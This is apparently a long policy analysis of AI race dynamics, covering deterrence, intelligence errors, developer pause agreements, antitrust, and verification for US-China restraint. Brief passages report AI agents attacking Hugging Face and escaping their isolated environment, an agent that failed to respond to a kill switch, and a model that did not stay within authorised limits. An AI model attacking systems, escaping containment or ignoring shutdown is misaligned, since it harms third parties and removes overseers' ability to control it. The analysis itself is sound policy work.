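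### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM requires states to observe more than they can. A state might miss a real bid for dominance. For instance, American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese developer had adopted a powerful new model design, letting China get superintelligence first. Or a state might raise a false alarm. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage Chinese AI projects, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

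Arnold expects such errors partly because states would watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively visible, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. Although the United States had been monitoring Chinese AI closely for years, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to build than American frontier models. Its developers gave part of the credit to better algorithms.

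AI progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. If it is, a state that expects its rival to attack on mere suspicion has a reason to strike first, and the rival can reason the same way.

States would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States and several more in allied European countries, and some of these developers have many sites. He thinks China has the easier task, partly because open societies are easier to spy on. One advantage for the United States is that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models.

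Spying on a rival can itself cause a crisis, because the rival cannot be sure whether the spy came to monitor its progress or to steal its methods. States that fear sabotage also have good reason to hide their progress or spread false reports that they are behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, reply that poor visibility is a problem in any AI race. *Against racing to AGI* similarly says that both a race and a deterrence regime make nuclear escalation more likely, but it does not say which is more dangerous.

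The reply is right that rejecting MAIM would not make foreign AI projects easier to see. But MAIM can make a mistaken estimate more harmful, because states would already be prepared to act on it. In an ordinary race, a false alarm might lead only to more spending on AI. The proposed talks and inspections are a better answer because they could make such errors less common. Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work if states tracked more kinds of progress and agreed on clear thresholds for action.

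### How false alarms add up

Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of large AI projects are bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those, but also flag 10 per cent of the other projects by mistake. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are real bids and the agencies flag 45 of them. They also flag 95 of the 950 ordinary projects. The chance that a flagged project is a real bid is therefore

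45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

The numbers are illustrative, but changing them shows which improvements would help most:

| Assumption | Chance that a flagged project is a real bid | Share of real bids missed |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 32% | 10% |
| Agencies flag 99% of real bids | 34% | 1% |
| Agencies flag only 1% of ordinary projects | 83% | 10% |
| Two independent agencies must both flag a project | 81% | 19% |
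| 10% of projects are real bids | 50% | 10% |

Cutting false alarms makes a flag much more reliable, while catching more of the real bids barely changes its reliability. Asking a second agency also helps, but only if the two make different mistakes. If both rely on the same records of chip shipments, their agreement adds little evidence. Requiring both to agree also nearly doubles the number of real bids missed.

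The last row shows how much depends on what a government believed beforehand. In the earlier sabotage example, a state attacked if it thought a project was more than 37.5 per cent likely to succeed. If every real bid would succeed and no other project would, a state that initially thinks 5 per cent of projects are real bids gives a flagged project a 32 per cent chance of success and does not attack. A state that starts from 10 per cent, with the same intelligence and risks, gives it a 50 per cent chance and attacks. The tipping point is a starting belief of 6.25 per cent, and no government could estimate the true share that precisely.

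### The beliefs both sides must share

According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence requires governments to share some beliefs about AI, as well as to have accurate intelligence about each other's projects: they "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". Each has to think that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, or it would have little reason to attack a rival's project. Each also has to know that the other thinks so, or it would not expect an attack.

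Suppose China is terrified of an American superintelligence, but American officials think China sees AI as just another industry. The United States starts recursive AI self-improvement without expecting trouble, and China attacks. Both governments acted reasonably given what they believed. If instead China is unconcerned but American officials think it is terrified, the United States might hold back because of a danger that does not exist, as Britain did when it overestimated the threat from German bombers.

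Everyone who could start recursive AI self-improvement or order an attack has to share these beliefs about the rival's projects and threats. *Against racing to AGI* cites a saying linked to the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". In the United States, that person could be an executive at a private company who has no access to the government's intelligence on China.

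Nuclear deterrence had an advantage because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown every government what the weapons could do. No comparable event has shown what a superintelligence could do. Hendrycks himself doubted that China was paying attention to such ideas in early 2025, which suggests that rivals lacked the shared beliefs then.

### How companies add noise

Foreign governments learn much about American AI from companies, which write mainly for customers, investors and regulators. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that, as of May, its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged at the company. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai repeated the figure and the report's warning that AI might improve faster than governments could respond. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, notes that the report came three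 days after Anthropic filed for a stock market listing.

A Chinese analyst would have to decide whether the report was a warning that a recursion was close, an advertisement to investors, or both. The analyst could not tell from the figure alone, because AI can write most of a company's code while people still decide what to build.

Analysts also have to allow for models that the public cannot use. In April, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release broadly because of its hacking abilities, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Rivals learned far more from the document than they would have if Anthropic had published nothing, but it also gave them reason to wonder what other models American developers were withholding.

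*Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. For instance, a company might delay a model to protect its reputation, and a foreign government might mistake the delay for American policy.

A company's promises at home can also sound different abroad. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic narrowed its pledge to delay dangerous models, so that it applies only while the company believes it has "a significant lead". An American reader might see a company that refuses to lose to less careful competitors, while a Chinese reader might conclude that its caution will end once Chinese developers catch up.

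AI agents can send signals that nobody intended. Jervis describes a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, when American and German representatives there behaved provocatively and each government tended to assume that the other's representatives were following official policy. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a much worse misunderstanding if they had attacked a Chinese government laboratory instead.

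### When a safety order looks like punishment

Companies and their own governments misread each other too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts that, before the June export order, Anthropic had disputed how serious the security flaw in its models was. The company was already fighting the Pentagon, whose technology chief, Emil Michael, said in July that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". An Anthropic executive could reasonably see the export order as another attack, while an official worried about hackers could just as reasonably see Anthropic's reply as an excuse to keep selling a dangerous model.

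Much of the evidence fits both views, and Jervis warns that people often count such evidence as proof of their own theory. Another set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a related error, in which states attribute their own aggressive behaviour to circumstances but the other side's to its character. This may be why officials called Anthropic reckless while others suspected the officials of taking revenge.

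Secrecy makes these misunderstandings more likely. Washington's warning to Pearl Harbor failed partly because officials wrongly believed that General Short had received the intercepted Japanese messages they had read. Officials who know about a foreign hacking campaign may overestimate how urgent a letter from them will seem to a company that has never heard of the campaign.

How a company interprets an order affects what it does next. If it thinks officials are worried about a flaw, it has reason to fix the flaw, but if it thinks they are punishing it for its politics, it may spend money on lawyers and lobbyists instead.

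A government can also misjudge what its target fears. Jervis describes how Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops into a conflict in Cuba if the fighting damaged American property. Both factions thought intervention would help them, so they attacked American property. A threat of nationalisation might likewise appeal to a developer that could no longer pay for the data centres it had ordered.

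### Hotlines, costly signals and shared tests

Governments could start by studying how others see them. Jervis says one would expect every government to have an office that reconstructs its rivals' view of the world, and every policy paper to discuss how important audiences would see each option. Governments usually don't do this, although it would cost very little compared with a war.

Once a crisis has begun, rivals need a quick way to talk. CSET points out that the United States benefited from the hotline to Moscow that followed the Cuban missile crisis. A similar line for AI would help most with accidents. If a company's agents attacked a foreign network, its government could say at once that it had not ordered the attack and was shutting the agents down. A hotline would help less with a suspected bid for dominance, because a state making such a bid would also deny it. *Against racing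 to AGI* adds that hotlines may become less useful if military AI leaves leaders less time to decide.

A denial is easier to believe if lying would be costly. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, CSET describes two other kinds of costly signal. The sender keeps paying installment costs over time, for example by continually accounting for the AI chips in its data centres. It pays reducible costs up front but can recover them over time, depending on what it does. Investment in more interpretable models is an example. Installment costs seem especially useful for AI, because a rival can check regularly whether the sender is still paying them.

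Patell and Guest give two reasons why such signals may still fail to reassure a rival that fears superintelligence. First, a penalty that restrains a state today might mean little to a state that dominates the world. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 10 and domination is worth 100, a state that plans to dominate will make the promise and break it later. Second, the state's intentions could change because new leaders take over or the old ones become more ambitious as their power grows.

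Reassurance is more promising if the rival is uncertain, as real governments usually are. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI can give one state dominance, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. Multiplying these gives about 38 per cent, just above the 37.5 per cent threshold for attacking in the earlier example. If American signals lowered the last figure from 60 to 50 per cent, the total would fall to 32 per cent, and China would no longer gain by attacking, even though it would still distrust the United States.

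If American and Chinese researchers ran the same tests on each other's models, both governments could judge the other's capabilities more accurately than they can from company announcements. The tests would reveal little about intentions, though, and nothing about models that a developer kept hidden. They could also cause alarm by showing that a rival was close to automating AI research. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that transparency can conflict with security, and detailed test results might also help a rival improve its own models.

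Shared tests are easier to arrange between a government and a company because the government can require them by law and the company can demand to see the results. If Anthropic and the White House had agreed beforehand on how to measure how serious a jailbreak is, they would have had less to argue about in June, and Anthropic would have had less reason to suspect a political motive.

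## Restraint agreed among developers

Frontier developers might avoid a race by agreeing among themselves to slow down, without a government threat. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Whether such an agreement can work depends on what each developer would gain by breaking it.

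### Waiting if others wait

A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "I will wait if you wait". It can solve the stag hunt described earlier, in which developers race only because they fear that their rivals will. If each developer makes this promise and can check that the others are keeping it, none has a reason to race.

A promise of restraint does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise, so its rival has no reason to rely on it. A contract with heavy damages would make the promise reliable, but the developers would then depend on a court, and so on a government's threat to enforce the contract.

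Developers can sometimes keep an agreement without a court to enforce it if they would notice cheating quickly. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are monthly and two developers agree to wait for a year. A cheat gets 4 points a month instead of 3 until its rival notices, and 2 points a month once both are racing. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheat gains 1 point and then loses 11 if the rival notices after one month, but gains 8 and loses only 4 if the rival takes eight months. The threat that a rival will start racing too deters cheating. That threat is weak near the end of the pause, when little time remains to retaliate, and useless if a lead of a few months would decide the race.

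Adding developers makes agreement harder even in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a developer with one rival would wait if it was more than 50 per cent confident that the rival would wait too. With five rivals, any of which could spoil the pause, it would need to be about 87 per cent confident in each, assuming they decide independently. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's June offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

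OpenAI made an older promise with a different condition. In its charter, it committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If rivals believed this promise, they would have less to fear from OpenAI near the end of the race. But OpenAI decides which projects count as safety-conscious, and Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors.

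### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a narrower pledge that applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

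Competition is the most likely reason for the change. In both games above, a developer that waits while its rival races gets the worst result, so the old pledge would have hurt Anthropic most when a careless rival was close behind. The Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic at the time, over limits on military use.

Taken literally, the new pledge would not require Anthropic to hold back when a rival was close behind, even if that rival was willing to wait. The June offer covers this case because it depends on what rivals do, not on how far behind they are.

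Altman has a different criticism of such policies. He said in September that they focus on the release of finished models and pay too little attention to what happens during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

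### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI's first pause came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Inc. Russia adds that the pause covered one of the models involved, while engineers strengthened the isolated environment the agents had escaped.

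In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that an agent had failed to respond to a kill switch. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

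Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, from November to January, was more deliberate. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, though smaller-scale research continued.

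There is little sign that government pressure caused these steps. Neither company mentioned an official demand when explaining them. In July Altman said he had himself raised the need to slow down with White House officials. Trump called the executives' fears a "sick conspiracy" in September, and Michael's export-control threat came in October, too late to have influenced OpenAI's decision. Both companies had seen the June order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order may have made them more cautious. But OpenAI had a simpler reason to pause, since its agents had repeatedly escaped its control.

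The pauses are weak evidence about conditional commitments because neither company made its pause depend on the other's. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

Outsiders also struggle to confirm such pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. That filing is the best evidence that a voluntary pause happened.

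Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. One would expect this gap from a developer that would wait longer if its rivals had to wait too, but also from one that tends to recommend more restraint than it practices.

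### The employees' letter

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urges the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories say no developer can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

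In a better-known letter of 2023, the Future of Life Institute had asked the developers themselves to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead says that no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. The employees instead asked a government to provide that confidence.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Their support makes the letter better evidence of what the companies would accept, but weaker evidence of independent alarm. Inc. Russia notes that large developers may profit from making their models sound dangerous. Altman said the difficulty was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors through regulation or appearing to collude.

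### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not think the steps had to come in strict order.

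He did not support a pause in 2023, because he thought models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He also warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right on both points, developers have more to gain from waiting together and less from racing ahead. In the payoff tables, this change turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Developers who don't share his view would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

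Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would restrict release but not internal use, and Amodei worries mainly about AI systems that developers use internally to build their successors.

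The evaluators have since started work. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and in November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A competitor could not easily have learned that from outside. However, Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If evaluators cannot see everything an employee can, a rival has less reason to trust their word that a developer is waiting.

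Developers have made less progress on limiting the pace together. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that they agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published its own record as a first step. A common measure would help developers define the limits in a conditional commitment, but it would not give them a reason to keep that commitment.

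Amodei has meanwhile turned to legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies in September to set standards together while laws were being written. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for a federal law, including the 60-to-90-day waiting period. UA.News reports that he thinks only a law can make all developers comply.

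### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

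Each company promised to monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor must each check that these controls work. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law may make sense, as The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports.

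None of these terms requires a developer to wait for anything. The accord has no legal force and sets no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is also weaker than Amodei's proposal in one respect, because auditors can visit periodically, whereas embedded evaluators would remain with the developer.

The accord can be read as voluntary coordination. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball presents it as a decision to stick to self-regulation. Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to admit outside evaluators, so they promised little new by signing it. The president, who also signed it, did not want new rules.

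The joint commitment can also be read as agreement under an implied threat. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that a public promise could allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish a company that breaks it. The commitment does not say which other sanctions the government might use, and Cato asks whether they could include export controls like those that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. Huang signed even though he had called fears about AI a "distraction", so belief in the danger cannot explain every signature.

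Implied threats probably matter more to whether companies keep the accord than to why they signed it. Signing required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, but good controls and honest audits will be expensive, and a company may be tempted to choose a lenient auditor. The threat also gives companies little guidance on how to behave. Cato notes that nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust" or whether a good audit protects a company from being sued, so a developer cannot be sure that complying will spare it.

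Companies have since signed more voluntary documents. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that in December accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement that made developers wait might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to conspire in restraint of trade. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

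Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because they have agreed nothing |
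| Each contracts separately with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still limits another's output |
| They sign a formal agreement with each other | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |

A plaintiff would use the features that make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, as evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks that a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more sympathetically, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages without knowing whether it would.

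The government's threat of antitrust enforcement deters developers from agreeing on restraint. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that it may even discourage joint safety testing and information sharing. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, and that Congress create safe harbours for responsible cooperation. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance from the agencies would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits.

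Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also replace the agreement with coercion. Altman argues that companies need not wait for an exemption before improving their own safety work. That is true of auditors and safety cases, which a developer can adopt alone, but it does not help with a joint pause.

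### The nuclear industry's inspectors

Competitors in the American nuclear industry have long checked each other's safety. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and public support for nuclear power fell to 46 per cent, from 69 per cent in 1977, so one company's failure hurt the whole industry. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends as a model for AI.

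INPO inspects and rates plants using teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The ratings put pressure on companies because chief executives learned how their plants compared with those of their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer took the ratings into account when it set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, reinforced both pressures because it could shut down a badly run plant. Live Science similarly concludes that private coordination works only when public authority supports it.

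AI developers have a reason to agree on restraint, since an accident at one company could bring strict rules or public anger on all of them. Musk has suggested that developers review each other's advanced models before release, and Hassabis has proposed a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

The comparison with INPO is weaker in two respects. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an inspector from another company was not looking at a direct competitor's secrets, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would be. INPO also helped companies run their plants safely and never asked them to stop building better ones. Its example therefore supports peer inspection of security and testing much more than it supports an agreement to slow down. Critics also fear that industry bodies can become cartels or public relations exercises.

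### The developer that stays outside

The main objection to all such agreements is that a single developer that stays out can undo them. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to follow the accord. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Many of the developers most likely to stay out are Chinese companies that publish their model weights, and Axios reports that their models are closing the gap.

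The harm a developer outside the agreement does depends on how far behind it is and how long the others pause. If the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind, as Ferren estimates, a six-week pause would shorten the American lead. A two-year pause would eliminate it, unless the Chinese developers slowed down too.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that other companies could refuse to deal with a developer that stays out of it. Hospitals and banks could decline to buy models that no independent auditor had checked. Courts might also treat the agreement's controls as normal good practice, as Cato suggests, and an outsider that ignored them would then be more likely to lose a lawsuit. But customers have little leverage over a company that gives its model away. Insurers could also refuse to cover the outsider, but it could operate without insurance unless the law or its customers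 required it.

An outsider would find it harder to do without chips. Nvidia signed the accord, but the accord does not require it to refuse to sell to companies that did not sign. If the other signatories pressed Nvidia to refuse, the outsider could sue them for organising a boycott, which antitrust law also restricts. A government can lawfully cut off the chips through export controls or a licensing law, but a developer that gets its chips from another country could carry on.

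## Restraint agreed between states

Even if American developers slow down together, a Chinese rival may overtake them. The American and Chinese governments could remove much of that risk by agreeing to restrain their own developers. But neither could take the other to court for cheating, so each would need some other reason to rely on the agreement.

### When restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Many people believe instead that a government that holds back lets its rival win. Which view is right depends on what a state expects to lose by racing.

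The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* offers a useful starting point in its example of a nuclear arms race. Building the weapons costs a state 1 point, and a state that gets them first takes 2 points from its rival. If both build them, each pays the cost and takes nothing:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A races | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by racing whatever B does. Now suppose that a race to superintelligence has the same payoffs, but also creates a danger that costs each state *D* points on average, whether one of them races or both do. The winner might lose control of its AI, for instance. If *D* is 2, the payoffs become:

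| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A races | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

This is a stag hunt, in which A does best by copying B. If *q* is the probability A assigns to B waiting, A does better to wait when

*qD* > 1

If *D* is 2, A has to be more than 50 per cent confident that B will wait, and if *D* is 4, more than 25 per cent. If *D* is 1 or less, no level of confidence is enough.

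In this example, Martin and Kelly's conclusion depends on *D* being greater than 1, meaning a state would lose more from the danger it created than it would gain by winning. Even then, as in any stag hunt, each state has to trust the other enough to cooperate.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gains supremacy. This is right if the rival is certain to race, since a state that holds back still faces the danger and also loses the race. But if the rival is holding back, a state that races creates a danger it would also suffer from. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), which models two rivals that cannot directly observe each other's compliance, finds that fear of catastrophe partly deters a state from cheating when its rival holds back.

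Restraint depends on whether leaders believe that *D* is large. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* in the Hindustan Times. A president who believes this will not find restraint rational, however great the danger actually is. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes a more cautious claim than Martin and Kelly do. It argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

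### What inspectors would have to check

Martin and Kelly (2026) claim in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Under an agreement to limit training, inspectors would have to find out how many advanced chips a state has, what those chips are being used for and whether any training run has exceeded the limit. If the agreement also banned some kinds of research, inspectors would have to look for that research too.

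| What inspectors need to know | What governments can use today | What they would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the state has | Sales records, satellite images of large data centres | An international register, with regular counts |
| What the chips are doing | Power use, and logs that the operator controls | Records that the operator cannot alter unnoticed |
| Whether a training run passed the limit | The developer's own account | A comparison of those records with the chips' total capacity |
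| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Spies and whistleblowers | Audits and interviews with researchers |

A draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 shows how chip counts and training limits would fit together. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, different numbers of chips would reach the training limit in these times:

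| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16, the largest group exempt from monitoring | About 4 years |
| 5,000 | Under 5 days |
| 100,000 | Under 6 hours |

A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use to a state trying to cheat. But a large data centre could exceed the limit in less than a day, so occasional visits would not be enough. Inspectors would need a continuous record of what the chips had done.

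An article in War on the Rocks describes how the United States and China could share records of chip use. Developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would be legally required to generate these records in a form that reveals any tampering. A technical secretariat run by both governments would receive only narrowly specified information, to help protect trade secrets. According to the article, a real arrangement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

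These records would have to come from companies, so a government that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove that it is complying. RAND therefore recommends that states treat licences, audits, incident reports and registers of computing power as part of their national security. It also recommends investing in trusted hardware and in confidential computing, which can let a company prove something about a computation without revealing its contents.

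These techniques would be a promising subject for joint research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification as an area where rivals could cooperate with relatively little risk. Both sides would find it easier to trust a method they had built together, and learning how to check a training run doesn't necessarily help anyone build a more powerful model.

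Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they let developers train equally capable models with less computing. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the limit four years from now will achieve what would take 81 times as much computing today. An agreement could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but runs just over a lower limit would be easier to hide. MIRI's draft would restrict some AI research partly for this reason. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, however, because researchers can work on algorithms with few chips and much of what they learn is in their heads.

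### Three designs and what happens to violators

MIRI's draft is the strictest of the main designs because it would halt progress towards superintelligence. The companion text *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers illustrative wording by people who say they are not experts in international law. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. He acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

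Under Scher's draft agreement, possible penalties for a violator range from sanctions to the destruction of its AI infrastructure. The agreement would therefore keep much of the threat that MAIM relies on. But states would have agreed on a limit and inspected one another's chips before anyone attacked, so they would have better evidence that an attack was justified, and the target would have accepted the rule it broke. An attack on a state with nuclear weapons could still start a nuclear war.

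A second design copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would set safety standards, inspect developers and large data centres, and monitor big training runs. It could also offer countries access to chips or to the leading models if they gave up frontier training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology.

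Like the IAEA, such an agency would not punish violators itself. The IAEA reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty. An AI agency that relied on the Council could therefore help restrain smaller countries but could not punish either of the two states that matter most. Its findings would still be useful to those two, because each could respond on its own if the other cheated. A state can also leave such a system. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

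A third approach combines a shared institution with threats from individual states. An international organisation would keep most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities. The organisation could deny violators access to its chips and models, and member states could shut down dangerous projects themselves, through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. With fewer sites to watch, inspectors would be less likely to miss a large training run. But a host country might seize the facility on its territory, and a member could use its off-switch to extract concessions unrelated to AI.

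An article in Lawfare proposes that the United States and China jointly set up and run the world's best AI laboratory, so that both would get transformative AI at the same time and neither could dominate the other. A partner that left would presumably lose access to later models, but it would keep what its researchers had learned. The two governments would still need inspections, since either could be running a better laboratory in secret.

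### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. These controls apply whether or not China shows restraint, so they work by denial. They have left China with much less computing power. An Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times puts China's computing power at one-seventh of America's, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at about one-sixteenth.

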